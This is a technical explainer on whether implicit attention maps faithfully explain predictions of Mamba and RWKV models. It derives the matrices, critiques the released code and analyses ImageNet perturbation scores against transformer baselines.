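# Testing whether implicit attention maps explain the predictions of Mamba and RWKV models

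## Attribution maps, faithfulness and the two kinds of model

Mamba and RWKV are neural networks for sequences, such as text or images cut into pieces. They read a sequence one element at a time and update a running summary, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the input. The transformer, the dominant design, instead compares every element with every other through a mechanism called attention, which produces a table of weights. Researchers often start with this table when they want to explain a transformer's answer. Mamba and RWKV do not compute such a table, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) reconstructed one for Mamba from the model's internal quantities and used it to map the image regions behind a prediction. The tests used to judge how far such maps can be trusted do not all measure the same thing.

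Suppose that a classifier built on Mamba labels a photograph "African elephant", and a map of the photograph highlights the animal's head and tusks. One way to check whether the classifier used those regions is to paint over them and run it again. If its score for "elephant" drops sharply, the map was probably right; if the score hardly changes, the map was wrong, or at least incomplete. One can also compare the map with an outline of the elephant drawn by a person, but this measures how well the map locates the elephant, not whether the classifier used it. The classifier may have relied on the dry grass, in which case a map that highlights the grass is correct and one that highlights the elephant is misleading.

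In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used several methods to draw maps for a small Mamba-type image model. In a picture of elephants, their own method highlighted every elephant and picked out the tusks. In another picture, it highlighted a Chinese watermark that the other methods missed or showed only in part, and which they believed had influenced the prediction. If they are right, a map confined to the labelled object would have looked better but explained the prediction less faithfully.

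An attribution map gives each piece of the input a score meant to express how much that piece contributed to a prediction. Its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and they consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

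Jacovi and Goldberg also described a fictional system to show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation or human-provided labels, since both reflect beliefs about what the model should have done. By that rule, comparing a map with a hand-drawn outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

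Painting over regions is one of a family of tests that Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure. These tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. The parts may not be independent, however. If one of an elephant's two tusks is covered, the classifier may do just as well with the other, so each tusk looks unimportant alone even though the pair is decisive. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass every such test and called for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can only approach it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may disagree.

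### From picture or sentence to prediction

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An image model cuts the picture into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. Every token enters the network as a list of numbers, and each position in that list is a channel. Most of the tests use an image model called Vision Mamba, whose smallest version has 384 channels in each layer. The network outputs logits, which are raw scores not yet converted into probabilities, one for each class or each possible next token.

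Image classifiers of this kind usually add a token, written [CLS], that corresponds to no part of the picture, and read the class from it. A map for an image therefore typically shows how strongly each patch influenced [CLS]. Vision Mamba places [CLS] at the end of the sequence in one version and in the middle in another. When Ali and colleagues averaged their maps over a test set, the patches near [CLS] had the most influence on it. Some of the brightness in any single map may thus reflect the position of [CLS] rather than the content of the picture.

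### The Mamba block

At the centre of Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, is a recurrence known as a selective state-space model, or S6. For one channel it reads

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at step t and y_t is its output. The hidden state h_t is a short list of numbers that stores what the channel has kept from the sequence so far. A_t sets how much of the old state survives the step, B_t how much of the new input enters, and C_t how the layer reads its output from the state. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every step. Mamba computes B_t and C_t from each token and sets A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a fixed learned matrix and the step size Δ_t depends on the token.

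Gu and Dao proved that in the simplest case this reduces to h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. If g is 0.1 throughout, an input enters with weight 0.1, and ten steps later its weight has shrunk to about 0.035. But if one of those ten tokens produces a g of 1, the weight of everything before it falls to zero. The weight an early token has later therefore depends on all the tokens in between.

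Gu and Dao tested the effect of this dependence on a task in which a model must memorise certain tokens scattered at random among noise. A plain network with the older, fixed recurrence reached 18.3% accuracy, and replacing that recurrence with S6 raised accuracy to 97.0%.

A full Mamba block adds a short convolution before the recurrence and a gate after it. The convolution replaces each token's value with a weighted sum of that value and the few just before it, and is followed by a smooth activation function called SiLU. For the gate, a second branch of the block computes a multiplier for each channel at each position and scales the recurrence's output by it. The gate moves nothing from one position to another, but it can shut off what the recurrence has gathered. Gating does not replace selection, since in the same memory task the complete Mamba block scored 56.4% with the old recurrence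 and 99.8% with S6. Image versions run the recurrence in both directions because the patches of a picture have no natural beginning.

### RWKV's time-mixing

*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide et al., 2023) describes a model that does something similar in a different way. Each block has a time-mixing part, which carries information between positions, and a channel-mixing part, which mostly transforms each position separately. Time-mixing starts with a token shift, which blends each token with the one before it. The layer then computes a key, a value and a "receptance" from the blend.

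The layer then takes a weighted average of the values seen so far. A past token's weight is the exponential of its key, multiplied by a constant factor below one for each step of distance. Each channel learns its own factor. If the factor is one half, a token four steps further back than another with the same key gets a sixteenth of the weight. The decay doesn't apply to the current token, which gets a separate learned adjustment. The layer then squeezes the receptance into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies the average by it, so the receptance acts as a gate much like Mamba's.

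RWKV differs from Mamba in two ways that affect how one reads a map. First, its weights, before the gate, are positive and sum to one, like attention weights in a transformer, whereas Mamba's can be negative and have no fixed total. Second, the rate of forgetting in this version of RWKV is the same for every input, so the content of a text influences the average only through the keys, and no token can empty the state as a Mamba token can.

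### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers had criticised the use of attention weights as explanations years before Mamba. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent text models with an attention layer on top, which gives each word's hidden state a weight and passes the weighted sum to a classifier. They argued that if the weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither expectation held reliably. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In one negative review the model attended to the word "waste", yet an alternative set of weights that favoured "was" gave practically the same output. They suspected that the recurrent layers were the cause, because the hidden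 state at "waste" may already hold information from every other word before attention is applied. Results from a simpler model that processed each word separately were consistent with this, with correlations of about 0.65 on the same reviews. There were exceptions, notably in medical records, where a few words strongly indicated a diagnosis of diabetes and changing the weights did change the prediction.

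Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights one example at a time, independently of the network that had learned to produce them, and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, then gave the weights to a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation. On movie reviews, this classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The learned weights therefore carried information about the words. But Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that the existence of such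 adversarial models should concern anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. Their defence supports attention as a plausible explanation much more strongly than as a faithful one.

This dispute also applies to models without attention layers, because the reconstructed matrix serves the same purpose as an attention matrix. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) defines a layer as an attention model if its output is a weighted mixture of its inputs and the weights depend on the input. Mamba's recurrence meets this definition exactly, even though the running model only updates h_t and never computes the weights explicitly. However, the match is exact only for a single step inside a single layer. Jain and Wallace's concern about mixing applies in full to a deep stack of recurrent layers, where the vector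 at one position soon contains information from many others, so a large weight on that position is not necessarily a large weight on the word there.

In Mamba, a token can change the state substantially and still have a negligible entry in the implicit attention matrix. This happens when it produces a large Δ_t, which clears the state, and a B_t close to zero, which adds almost nothing to it. Deleting the token would restore everything it had erased. Ordinary attention has a milder version of this problem, because removing a word also changes the weights of the others.

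Both papers from this group cite *Attention is not Explanation* but still use implicit attention maps, because work on explaining transformers relies heavily on attention matrices. This justification rests on common practice, so the maps still have to be judged by how well they score. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, hold that maps built on implicit attention inherit the limitations of attention as an explanation.

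### The main works in order

Three papers that shaped this subject appeared within about four months. Ali and colleagues posted theirs in March 2024, and its matrix covers only the S6 recurrence. In May 2024 the same three researchers, listed in a different order as Zimerman and colleagues, extended the matrix to Mamba's convolution, activation and gate, and built counterparts for RWKV and other recurrent models. They presented the extended method at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, before they published the original at the July 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

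MambaLRP followed in June 2024, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS that year. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer while trying to keep its total constant. It does not use an attention matrix. Montavon, Müller and Eberle, who wrote MambaLRP with Rezaei Jafari, had also written a 2022 paper with Ali and Wolf on relevance propagation in transformers.

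## How a recurrent layer is turned into a map

Drawing a map from a Mamba or RWKV model takes two stages. The first uses only algebra to rewrite each layer's computation as matrices of weights, one per channel. The second combines these matrices across channels and layers into one score per token, which requires choices that the algebra does not determine. Ali and colleagues worked out both stages for Mamba's recurrence. Zimerman and colleagues then replaced the matrices with fuller ones and kept the second stage the same.

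### Unrolling Mamba's recurrence

Take a single channel and start with an empty state, h_0 = 0. The first step gives h_1 = B_1 x_1. Substituting this into the second step gives h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2, and the third step multiplies all of that by A_3 and adds B_3 x_3. Each input enters the state once, through its own B, and every later step then rescales it by that step's A. Reading the state out through C gives

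y_i = Σ_{j≤i} α_ij x_j,  where α_ij = C_i (A_i A_{i−1} … A_{j+1}) B_j

The numbers α_ij form the S6-only matrix. Row i holds the weight of each token in output i, and entries to the right of the diagonal are zero because a token cannot influence earlier outputs. On the diagonal, the product of A's is empty, so each entry is C_i B_i.

In an invented example with three tokens and a state of one number, B and C equal 1 throughout, A_2 = 0.5 and A_3 = 0.9. The rows of the matrix are then (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.45, 0.9, 1). If the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the recurrence produces the states 2, 2 and 4.8. The last row of the matrix gives the same final value, since 0.45 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4.8. The first two inputs each contribute 0.9 to this total, because the first has half the weight of the second but is twice as large. Ranking the tokens by weight alone would put the second above the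 first, even though they contribute equally.

In a real Mamba layer, the state of each channel has several numbers. They don't interact because A is diagonal, so α_ij is a sum of such products, with one term for each number in the state. B_j in the formula is the product of the step size Δ_j and a vector that the layer computes from token j. Since A_t = exp(Δ_t A), the product of the A's equals exp((Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_i) A). The larger the sum of the later step sizes, the less of token j remains in the state.

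Ali and colleagues compare C_i to the query and Δ_j B_j to the key, the two vectors whose match sets the weight in ordinary attention. Ordinary attention has no counterpart to the exponential between them, because it depends on every token from j + 1 to i. They also offer a simplified version that replaces softplus, the smooth function that keeps Δ positive, with a function that sets negative numbers to zero. In this version, a token whose raw step size is negative causes no forgetting and gets a weight of zero.

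The layer computes Δ, B and C from all the channels of a token. All channels share the same B and C vectors before the layer applies the step size Δ, so the layer's matrices follow a common pattern. They differ in how quickly a token's influence decays and how strongly each token enters the state. Each channel has its own matrix, so a layer of the smallest Vision Mamba has 384, compared with three attention heads per layer in DeiT-Tiny, a transformer of similar size.

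### Adding the convolution, activation and gate

The S6-only matrix describes the recurrence exactly, but the recurrence does not receive the tokens in their original form. The convolution has already blended each one with its neighbours, so column 7 of the matrix belongs to a mixture of token 7 and the few before it. The gate then rescales what comes out. Zimerman and colleagues write these remaining steps as matrices as well and multiply them together:

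H = W′ α Z M

The rightmost matrix, M, acts first and performs the convolution. Each of its rows holds a shifted copy of the same short filter. Z applies the SiLU activation, which multiplies a number u by sigmoid(u), a value between 0 and 1, so Z is a diagonal matrix with sigmoid(u) for each position. The S6-only matrix, α, comes next. W′ is another diagonal matrix and holds the gate's multiplier for each position. The filter in M is the same for every input, while the other three matrices depend on the input.

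Suppose that the convolution in the three-token example adds half of the previous token to the current one, that the sigmoid values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and that the gate at the third position is 0.1. The last row of α is (0.45, 0.9, 1). Multiplying it by Z gives (0.27, 0.54, 0.8). M then adds half of each position's weight to the token before it, which gives (0.54, 0.94, 0.8), and the gate reduces this to (0.054, 0.094, 0.08). The second token now has more weight than the third because part of the second token also reached the recurrence through the third position.

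The gate doesn't change the ranking in this example. Within one channel, it multiplies a whole row by one number, so it can't change the ranking except to reverse it when the gate is negative. The gate matters when the second stage averages over channels, because a channel whose gate is close to zero at the position of interest adds almost nothing to the average. With the S6-only matrix, that channel counts as much as any other.

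Zimerman and colleagues leave out the linear layers at the start and end of the block because these mix channels and move nothing between positions. They also ignore biases, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. A bias in the convolution would add an offset to the output that belongs to no token. The Mamba code that Ali and colleagues distribute includes an optional term that adds D x_t to the output of the recurrence, where D is a number specific to the channel. Neither paper's formula includes this term, which would add D to every diagonal entry of α and so strengthen each token's weight in its own output. For Mamba-2, a later design with an extra normalisation after the gate, Zimerman and colleagues put one more diagonal matrix in front of H.

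### The RWKV matrix

RWKV needs no unrolling, because its time-mixing is already a weighted average. For one channel, let k_j be the key of token j, w the channel's decay rate and u the adjustment for the current token. Before normalisation, an earlier token j has the weight exp(k_j − (t − 1 − j)w) at step t, and the current token has exp(u + k_t). Let S_t be the sum of all these terms. Dividing by it gives the matrix:

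α_tj = exp(k_j − (t − 1 − j)w) / S_t for j < t

α_tt = exp(u + k_t) / S_t

Entries with j > t are zero. The gate multiplies row t by sigmoid(r_t), where r_t is the receptance, so the row sums to sigmoid(r_t) instead of one.

For another invented example, let the decay factor exp(−w) be 0.5, let exp(k_1) = 4 and exp(k_2) = 1, and let exp(u + k_3) = 2. At the third step, token 1 has decayed once, so its unnormalized weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Token 2 has not decayed and has an unnormalized weight of 1, and token 3 has one of 2. Dividing by their sum of 5 gives the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A gate of 0.5 would halve all three weights.

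Zimerman and colleagues print this matrix with different indices. For an earlier token, their numerator contains the current position's key instead of the earlier token's key. If that were correct, the relative weights of earlier tokens would depend only on their distance from the current position, whatever the words were. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the weighted average they start from has the right indices.

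As a deliberate simplification, the map for RWKV leaves out the token shift for the values but keeps it for the keys and the receptance. A matrix to the right of α, where Mamba has its convolution, could restore it. If the shift averaged each token with the one before it, the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 falling on the empty position before the first token. The third token, previously tied with the first for the most weight, would then have the least. The shift reaches only one position back in each layer, but in a short sentence that can move weight from "good" to "not".

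### From many matrices to one map

A Vision Mamba layer scans the image in both directions, so each channel has two matrices, one with zeros above the diagonal and one with zeros below it. Ali and colleagues add the two matrices, then average over the channels to get one matrix per layer, with a row and a column for every patch and for [CLS].

Three methods turn these matrices into a map. The first, raw attention, averages the matrices over the layers and takes a single row of the result. It treats each layer separately, so it does not account for information that reaches its destination in several steps.

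Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) devised for transformers in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to follow those steps. It adds the identity matrix I to each layer's matrix and multiplies the results. With two layers this gives

(I + α₂)(I + α₁) = I + α₁ + α₂ + α₂α₁

Each term represents a route information can take through the two layers. Because every block adds its output to its input, information can skip both layers (I), pass through only one of them (α₁ or α₂), or pass through the first and then the second (α₂α₁). In a transformer, each row of the attention matrix sums to one, so skipping a layer and passing through it get equal weight. Mamba's rows have no fixed sum, so the balance depends on how large the averaged weights are. Replacing the S6-only matrix with the full-layer matrix can therefore change this balance as well as the pattern of the weights.

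Neither raw attention nor rollout takes account of the class. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map is the same for both labels. Mamba-Attribution makes the map class-specific by including gradients, which measure how much the score of a chosen class would change in response to a small change inside the network. Each layer's matrix becomes

β = I + ( mean_d(∇y_d) ⊙ mean_d(α_d) )⁺

where d runs over the channels, ∇y_d is the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output in channel d, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. The β matrices of successive layers are then multiplied as in rollout.

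This formula is based on Transformer-Attribution, a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), which multiplies the gradient of each head's attention matrix by scores from relevance propagation and then averages over the heads. Ali and colleagues replaced the relevance scores with the implicit attention because they found that this gave better maps, and they took the gradient at the block's output so that it would reflect the gate as well as the recurrence. They also average over channels before multiplying, which loses information. For example, if one channel has a weight of 1 for a patch and a gradient of 0, and another has a weight of 0 and a gradient of 1, the patch doesn't affect the class score through either channel. The average of the two products is 0, but the product of the two averages is 0.25.

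All three recipes end by selecting one row. For image classifiers, this is the row of the [CLS] token, which is then reshaped into the grid of patches and smoothly enlarged to the size of the image. Zimerman and colleagues also append a [CLS] token to movie reviews when they fine-tune text classifiers. When a language model answers a question without such fine-tuning, Ali and colleagues use the row of the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

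### How the released code combines the gradient and the matrix

The formula for Mamba-Attribution is ambiguous about how to multiply the averaged gradient by the matrix. The gradient has one number per position, but the matrix has one per pair of positions, so the gradient could scale either the rows, which represent the positions that receive information, or the columns, which represent the positions that supply it.

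The code that Ali and colleagues released uses the gradient to scale the columns. Scaling the rows would seem more natural, because the gradient concerns the block's output and each row describes an output, but the [CLS] row would then have a single multiplier for all its patches, and the gradient would not change their order within the layer. With the columns scaled, a patch scores highly in a layer if [CLS] gives it a large weight and the class score also rises with the block's output at the patch's own position. These are two different effects, since the output at the patch's position can reach [CLS] only through later layers. No layers follow the last one, so if the gradient is the one in the formula, it is zero at every patch there and the last layer adds nothing to the map.

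The code departs from the formula in other ways:

- It takes the largest positive gradient across the channels, where the formula has the mean.
- It sets negative weights to zero in each channel before averaging, and not after the multiplication.
- It rescales the gradients and the weights to run from 0 to 1 in each layer.
- After adding the identity, it divides each row by its sum.
- It uses only the last nine of the model's 24 layers.

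In all three recipes, the calculation starts at the sixteenth layer, after fifteen layers have already moved information between positions. The code still treats the vector at each position as if it represented the patch that was originally there. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing in their recurrent text models, and a map built this way cannot undo it.

Rollout itself also differs. The raw-attention function in this code returns one value per patch only if each layer supplies a single row per channel, the [CLS] row, rather than a complete matrix. This agrees with an appendix where Ali and colleagues say the method's first stage computes the rows associated with [CLS], which takes far less time and memory than computing whole matrices. But rollout also needs the other rows, because they determine which patches had already passed information to one another. When the code adds the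 single [CLS] row to the identity matrix, the software copies that row into every row, as if every patch attended to the image exactly as [CLS] does.

Multiplying such matrices gives a final map that, apart from the entry of [CLS] for itself, is a weighted average of the [CLS] rows from the nine layers. If each of these rows adds up to 1, the earliest layer gets half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on. The map is therefore a form of raw attention with unequal layer weights, and it omits the routes through intermediate patches that rollout was meant to capture.

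This code draws maps for single images. For the segmentation experiment, Ali and colleagues refer users to the code of their follow-up paper, so the published scores may come from a version of the code without these features. According to the notes supplied with this code, all their experiments used the small Vision Mamba with [CLS] in the middle of the sequence. The forward scan carries information from the first 98 patches to [CLS] and the backward scan carries it from the other 98, so the two halves of each layer's map come from different sets of matrices.

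### Which steps are exact

One part of the procedure is exact, as anyone can check numerically. For a given input, multiplying the S6-only matrix by the values that enter the recurrence gives the recurrence's output. The full-layer matrix does the same for the larger part of the block that it covers, apart from the terms it leaves out.

The equality is weaker evidence than it may seem, because for any single input, infinitely many rows of weights produce the right output. In the three-token example, the weights (0.45, 0.9, 1) turn the inputs 2, 1 and 3 into 4.8, but so do the weights (2.4, 0, 0), which attribute the whole output to the first token. The first row is preferable because its numbers are the factors by which the recurrence actually scaled each input.

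Even this reason does not settle every choice. The gate multiplies the result of the recurrence by a number that the layer computes from the current token. The full-layer matrix includes this number in the weights of the tokens that passed through the recurrence. If the current token's content opens the gate wide, that token gets no credit for opening it. Similarly, a token whose large step size clears the state gets no credit for clearing it. The matrix also holds only for the input it was computed from. If the second token changed, A_2 might become 0 instead of 0.5, and the last row would change from (0.45, 0.9, 1) to (0, 0.9, 1).

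The steps that turn the matrices into a map are heuristic. Averaging over channels treats them all as equally important, although the linear layer at the end of the block weights them differently. It also lets opposite signs cancel. If one channel gives a patch a weight of 0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average is zero even though both channels used the patch. Setting negative entries to zero discards evidence that a patch counted against the class. All the recipes also leave out the values that the weights multiply, so the first two tokens in the three-token example would get different scores despite contributing equally.

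Between one recurrent layer and the next, linear layers and a normalisation spread the information in each channel over other channels in definite proportions. Rollout multiplies maps that have been averaged over channels, which adds another assumption, that every channel feeds every other channel equally. An exact account of two layers would have to track the channels separately, in a table with an entry for every combination of token pair and channel pair.

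Ali and colleagues justify averaging and removing negative values by test scores, having also tried the maximum, the minimum and absolute values. For images, they compared these options by how well the maps covered the labelled object, which measures plausibility. Choosing this way may make the map match the object better without making it a better account of what the model used.

The perturbation and segmentation tests score the finished map, so a good or poor result is hard to trace to the matrix, the averaging, the gradient term or the multiplication across layers. Comparing the S6-only matrix with the full-layer matrix is more informative, as long as the model and the recipe stay the same. Comparing Mamba-Attribution on Vision Mamba with Transformer-Attribution on DeiT changes the model, the matrix and the recipe at once.

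## Perturbation tests on images

Painting over the elephant and running the classifier again tests one map of one photograph. To score a method, researchers need many photographs and fixed rules for how much to paint over and in what order. The work on implicit attention takes its rules from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), which introduced Transformer-Attribution.

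### The masking protocol

The test uses the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph, draw a map for the class it predicts, and enlarge the map so that every pixel has a score.
2. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Black out the top 10% of pixels, run the classifier again, and record whether its first choice is the correct class.
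4. Do the same for larger shares, up to 90%, keeping the original ranking throughout.
5. Average the results over all photographs to get the top-1 accuracy (the share of correct first choices) at each level of masking, and take the area under this curve between 10% and 90%.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 starting from the bottom of the ranking.

Positive perturbation removes the pixels that the map ranks as most relevant first. If the map is good, accuracy should collapse early, so a lower AUC is better. Negative perturbation starts with the least relevant pixels, so accuracy should stay high for longer and a higher AUC is better. ViM-S divides an image into 196 patches, so 10% of the pixels cover the area of about 20 patches.

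Removing 30% of the pixels by positive perturbation leaves the 70% that the map ranks as least relevant, which tests whether the classifier can manage without the most relevant pixels. Removing 70% by negative perturbation leaves only the top 30%, which tests whether those pixels are enough by themselves.

Because the masks grow, the test handles redundant evidence, such as the elephant's two tusks, better than removing one region at a time would. If a map ranks both tusks highly, the test soon masks both, and it rightly scores better than a map that ranks one tusk first and the other last.

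### From a curve to an area

Suppose that accuracy under positive perturbation is 60% with a tenth of the pixels masked, and then 40, 25, 15, 10, 6, 4, 2 and finally 1% with nine tenths masked. Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the strips, each 0.1 wide, gives

0.1 × (60/2 + 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 1/2) = 13.25

The range from 0.1 to 0.9 is 0.8 wide, so dividing the area by 0.8 gives the average accuracy over the range, 16.56. Either the area or the average could be called the AUC, and neither Chefer and colleagues nor the two papers on Mamba specify which one they report. Ali and colleagues built their code on the transformer code, whose usage notes, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *ahalev/transformer-explainability*, give one command for saving the maps and another for masking the images, with a switch for the reverse order, but no formula for the area.

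The published values are compatible with both readings. ViM-S classifies 80.5% of intact photographs correctly, so an undivided area could not exceed 0.8 × 80.5 = 64.4 unless masking improved the model's accuracy. The highest area reported for it here is 51.31, which would mean an average accuracy of about 64% if undivided and 51% if divided. Division would multiply every area by 1.25, so it cannot change which of two maps scores better if both scores use the same convention. But the convention does matter when comparing these areas with figures from elsewhere or converting them into accuracies.

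### The perturbation gap

The perturbation gap is the area for negative perturbation minus the area for positive perturbation. If the map in the example had an area of 44.15 when masking started from the bottom, its gap would be 44.15 − 13.25 = 30.9.

A map that ranks the pixels at random has an expected gap of zero. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so the expected area is the same in both orders. Reversing any ranking swaps the two areas and changes the sign of the gap.

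Subtracting also removes part of the effect of the model's own fragility, since a classifier that is sensitive to black pixels loses accuracy in both orders. Suppose a sturdy classifier has areas of 18 under positive perturbation and 48 under negative perturbation, and a fragile one loses 6 more points in each order, for areas of 12 and 42. The fragile classifier's map seems better under positive perturbation alone and worse under negative perturbation alone, but the gap between the two areas is 30 for both classifiers.

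However, this works only when the fragile classifier loses the same amount of accuracy in both orders. If it keeps three quarters of the sturdy one's accuracy at every step, its areas are 13.5 and 36, and the gap shrinks to 22.5 although the maps are equally good. A classifier that fails as soon as a tenth of the picture is black has a gap near zero with any map. The gap is a safer measure than either curve alone, but it still depends on the model as well as the map.

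### The scores

Ali and colleagues published the areas for the S6-only matrix and DeiT-S, and Zimerman and colleagues added those for the full-layer matrix. The gaps are differences between these areas.

| Model and matrix | Map | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Negative AUC (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM-S, S6-only | Raw attention | 17.27 | 34.03 | 16.8 |
| ViM-S, S6-only | Rollout | 18.81 | 41.86 | 23.1 |
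| ViM-S, S6-only | Mamba-Attribution | 16.62 | 39.63 | 23.0 |
| ViM-S, full-layer | Raw attention | 13.26 | 47.71 | 34.4 |
| ViM-S, full-layer | Rollout | 12.83 | 50.04 | 37.2 |
| ViM-S, full-layer | Mamba-Attribution | 11.35 | 51.31 | 40.0 |
| DeiT-S | Raw attention | 20.69 | 40.77 | 20.1 |
| DeiT-S | Rollout | 20.59 | 43.53 | 22.9 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer-Attribution | 15.35 | 48.09 | 32.7 |

### Two maps of the same model

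The most reliable comparison is between the two matrices on ViM-S, because the classifier, its starting accuracy and its general sensitivity to black pixels are the same. Any difference in score has to come from the ranking of the pixels. The full-layer matrix does better in both orders with all three kinds of map. The gap grows by 17.7 points for raw attention, 14.1 for rollout and 16.9 for Mamba-Attribution.

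Most of this gain comes from negative perturbation. For Mamba-Attribution, the area under the negative perturbation curve rises by 11.7 points, while the area under the positive one falls by only 5.3. The S6-only maps were already fairly good at finding pixels the classifier needed. Their main weakness was ranking some useful pixels near the bottom, where negative perturbation removes them early.

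The choice of matrix matters more here than the choice of recipe. Raw attention, the simplest recipe, has a gap of 34.4 with the full-layer matrix, while Mamba-Attribution, the most elaborate, has a gap of only 23.0 with the S6-only matrix. With the full-layer matrix, the gap is 2.8 points larger for rollout than for raw attention, and another 2.8 points larger for Mamba-Attribution.

Among the S6-only maps, the best one depends on the order of masking. Raw attention scores better than rollout under positive perturbation (17.27 versus 18.81) but much worse under negative perturbation (34.03 versus 41.86). This fits the sample images Ali and colleagues examined, where raw attention highlighted the relevant object but also showed activity across the whole image. Such a map can rank the most relevant pixels correctly and still rank the others poorly. Rollout and Mamba-Attribution have almost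 the same gap between their positive and negative scores, because the gradient term improves one score and worsens the other by about the same amount.

The S6-only figures are identical to the third decimal place in both papers, and Zimerman and colleagues mark them as previous results, so they probably copied them. If so, the comparison assumes that they kept every other detail the same when they ran the full-layer version, including which layers the map used and how it combined the gradient with the matrix. Their segmentation experiments suggest the match was close but not perfect. When they reduced their own method to the S6 step alone, its overlap with the labelled object was about one point below the figure that Ali and colleagues had published for Mamba-Attribution. A discrepancy of that size on the masking test would not explain a gain of 17 points.

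The convolution might also help for a reason largely unrelated to relevance. Zimerman and colleagues observed that it smooths the matrices, and a smoother map leads to masks with fewer scattered holes. Under negative perturbation, a compact mask can leave the object whole instead of damaging it from the start with scattered black pixels. The team removed the convolution, the activation and the gate one at a time only for the segmentation test, so it is unclear which of these parts produced the gain in the image masking scores.

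### ViM-S against DeiT-S

The table cannot rank the models by how easy they are to explain, because the gap also depends on the method of drawing the map. Mamba-Attribution has a gap of 40.0 with the full-layer matrix and 23.0 with the S6-only matrix, while Transformer-Attribution on DeiT-S has a gap of 32.7. The Mamba model therefore seems easier to explain than DeiT-S with the first matrix and harder with the second, even though neither classifier changed.

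Ali and colleagues warned against this use of their results, writing that the metrics compare explanation methods applied to the same model and that scores for two models do not show which is more explainable. For their later tests on large language models, they went further and called direct comparisons between methods specific to different architectures "not meaningful". They still placed ViM-S beside DeiT-S because they wanted to show that Mamba's maps are as useful as a transformer's. That claim is more modest, but it also relies on comparing scores across models. Zimerman and colleagues did not repeat the warning and described their method as outperforming its transformer counterparts.

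A second transformer shows more clearly how much the choice of model affects the scores. Chefer and colleagues ran rollout on ViT-base, a larger vision transformer, and obtained areas of 20.05 and 53.10, a gap of 33.1. Rollout on DeiT-S has a gap of 22.9. This difference of about 10 points between two transformers, with the same method, is larger than the 7-point lead of ViM-S over DeiT-S in the attribution scores. Transformer-Attribution on ViT-base has a gap of 37.1, so using ViT-base in place of DeiT-S would reduce Mamba's lead from 7 points to about 3, although ViT-base is not a fairer comparison because it is larger.

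Differences in fragility could be part of the reason. With raw attention and rollout, the S6-only maps gave ViM-S lower areas than DeiT-S in both orders, as one would expect from a more fragile classifier. Ali and colleagues suggested that Mamba might be more sensitive to blacked-out patches and proposed blurring them instead.

The full-layer results weaken this explanation without ruling it out. With these better maps, the same ViM-S has a larger area than DeiT-S under negative perturbation for all three recipes (47.71 against 40.77 for raw attention, for example). Blacking out pixels therefore cannot be the only reason for the earlier figure of 34.03, and much of the shortfall must have come from the S6-only map. ViM-S could still be more sensitive to blacked-out pixels than DeiT-S. Under positive perturbation, its full-layer areas are 4 to 8 points below those of DeiT-S, which could reflect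 better maps, greater sensitivity or both. The effect of black patches on a recurrent model is a separate problem, because they also change what its state carries forward.

### Missing baselines

Neither image table includes a random map. The expected gap of such a map is zero, but its two areas would show how quickly each classifier fails when the masking is unrelated to relevance. Reporting these areas for both ViM-S and DeiT-S would help separate the fragility of the classifiers from the quality of the maps. Ali and colleagues do plot a random baseline in their tests on movie reviews.

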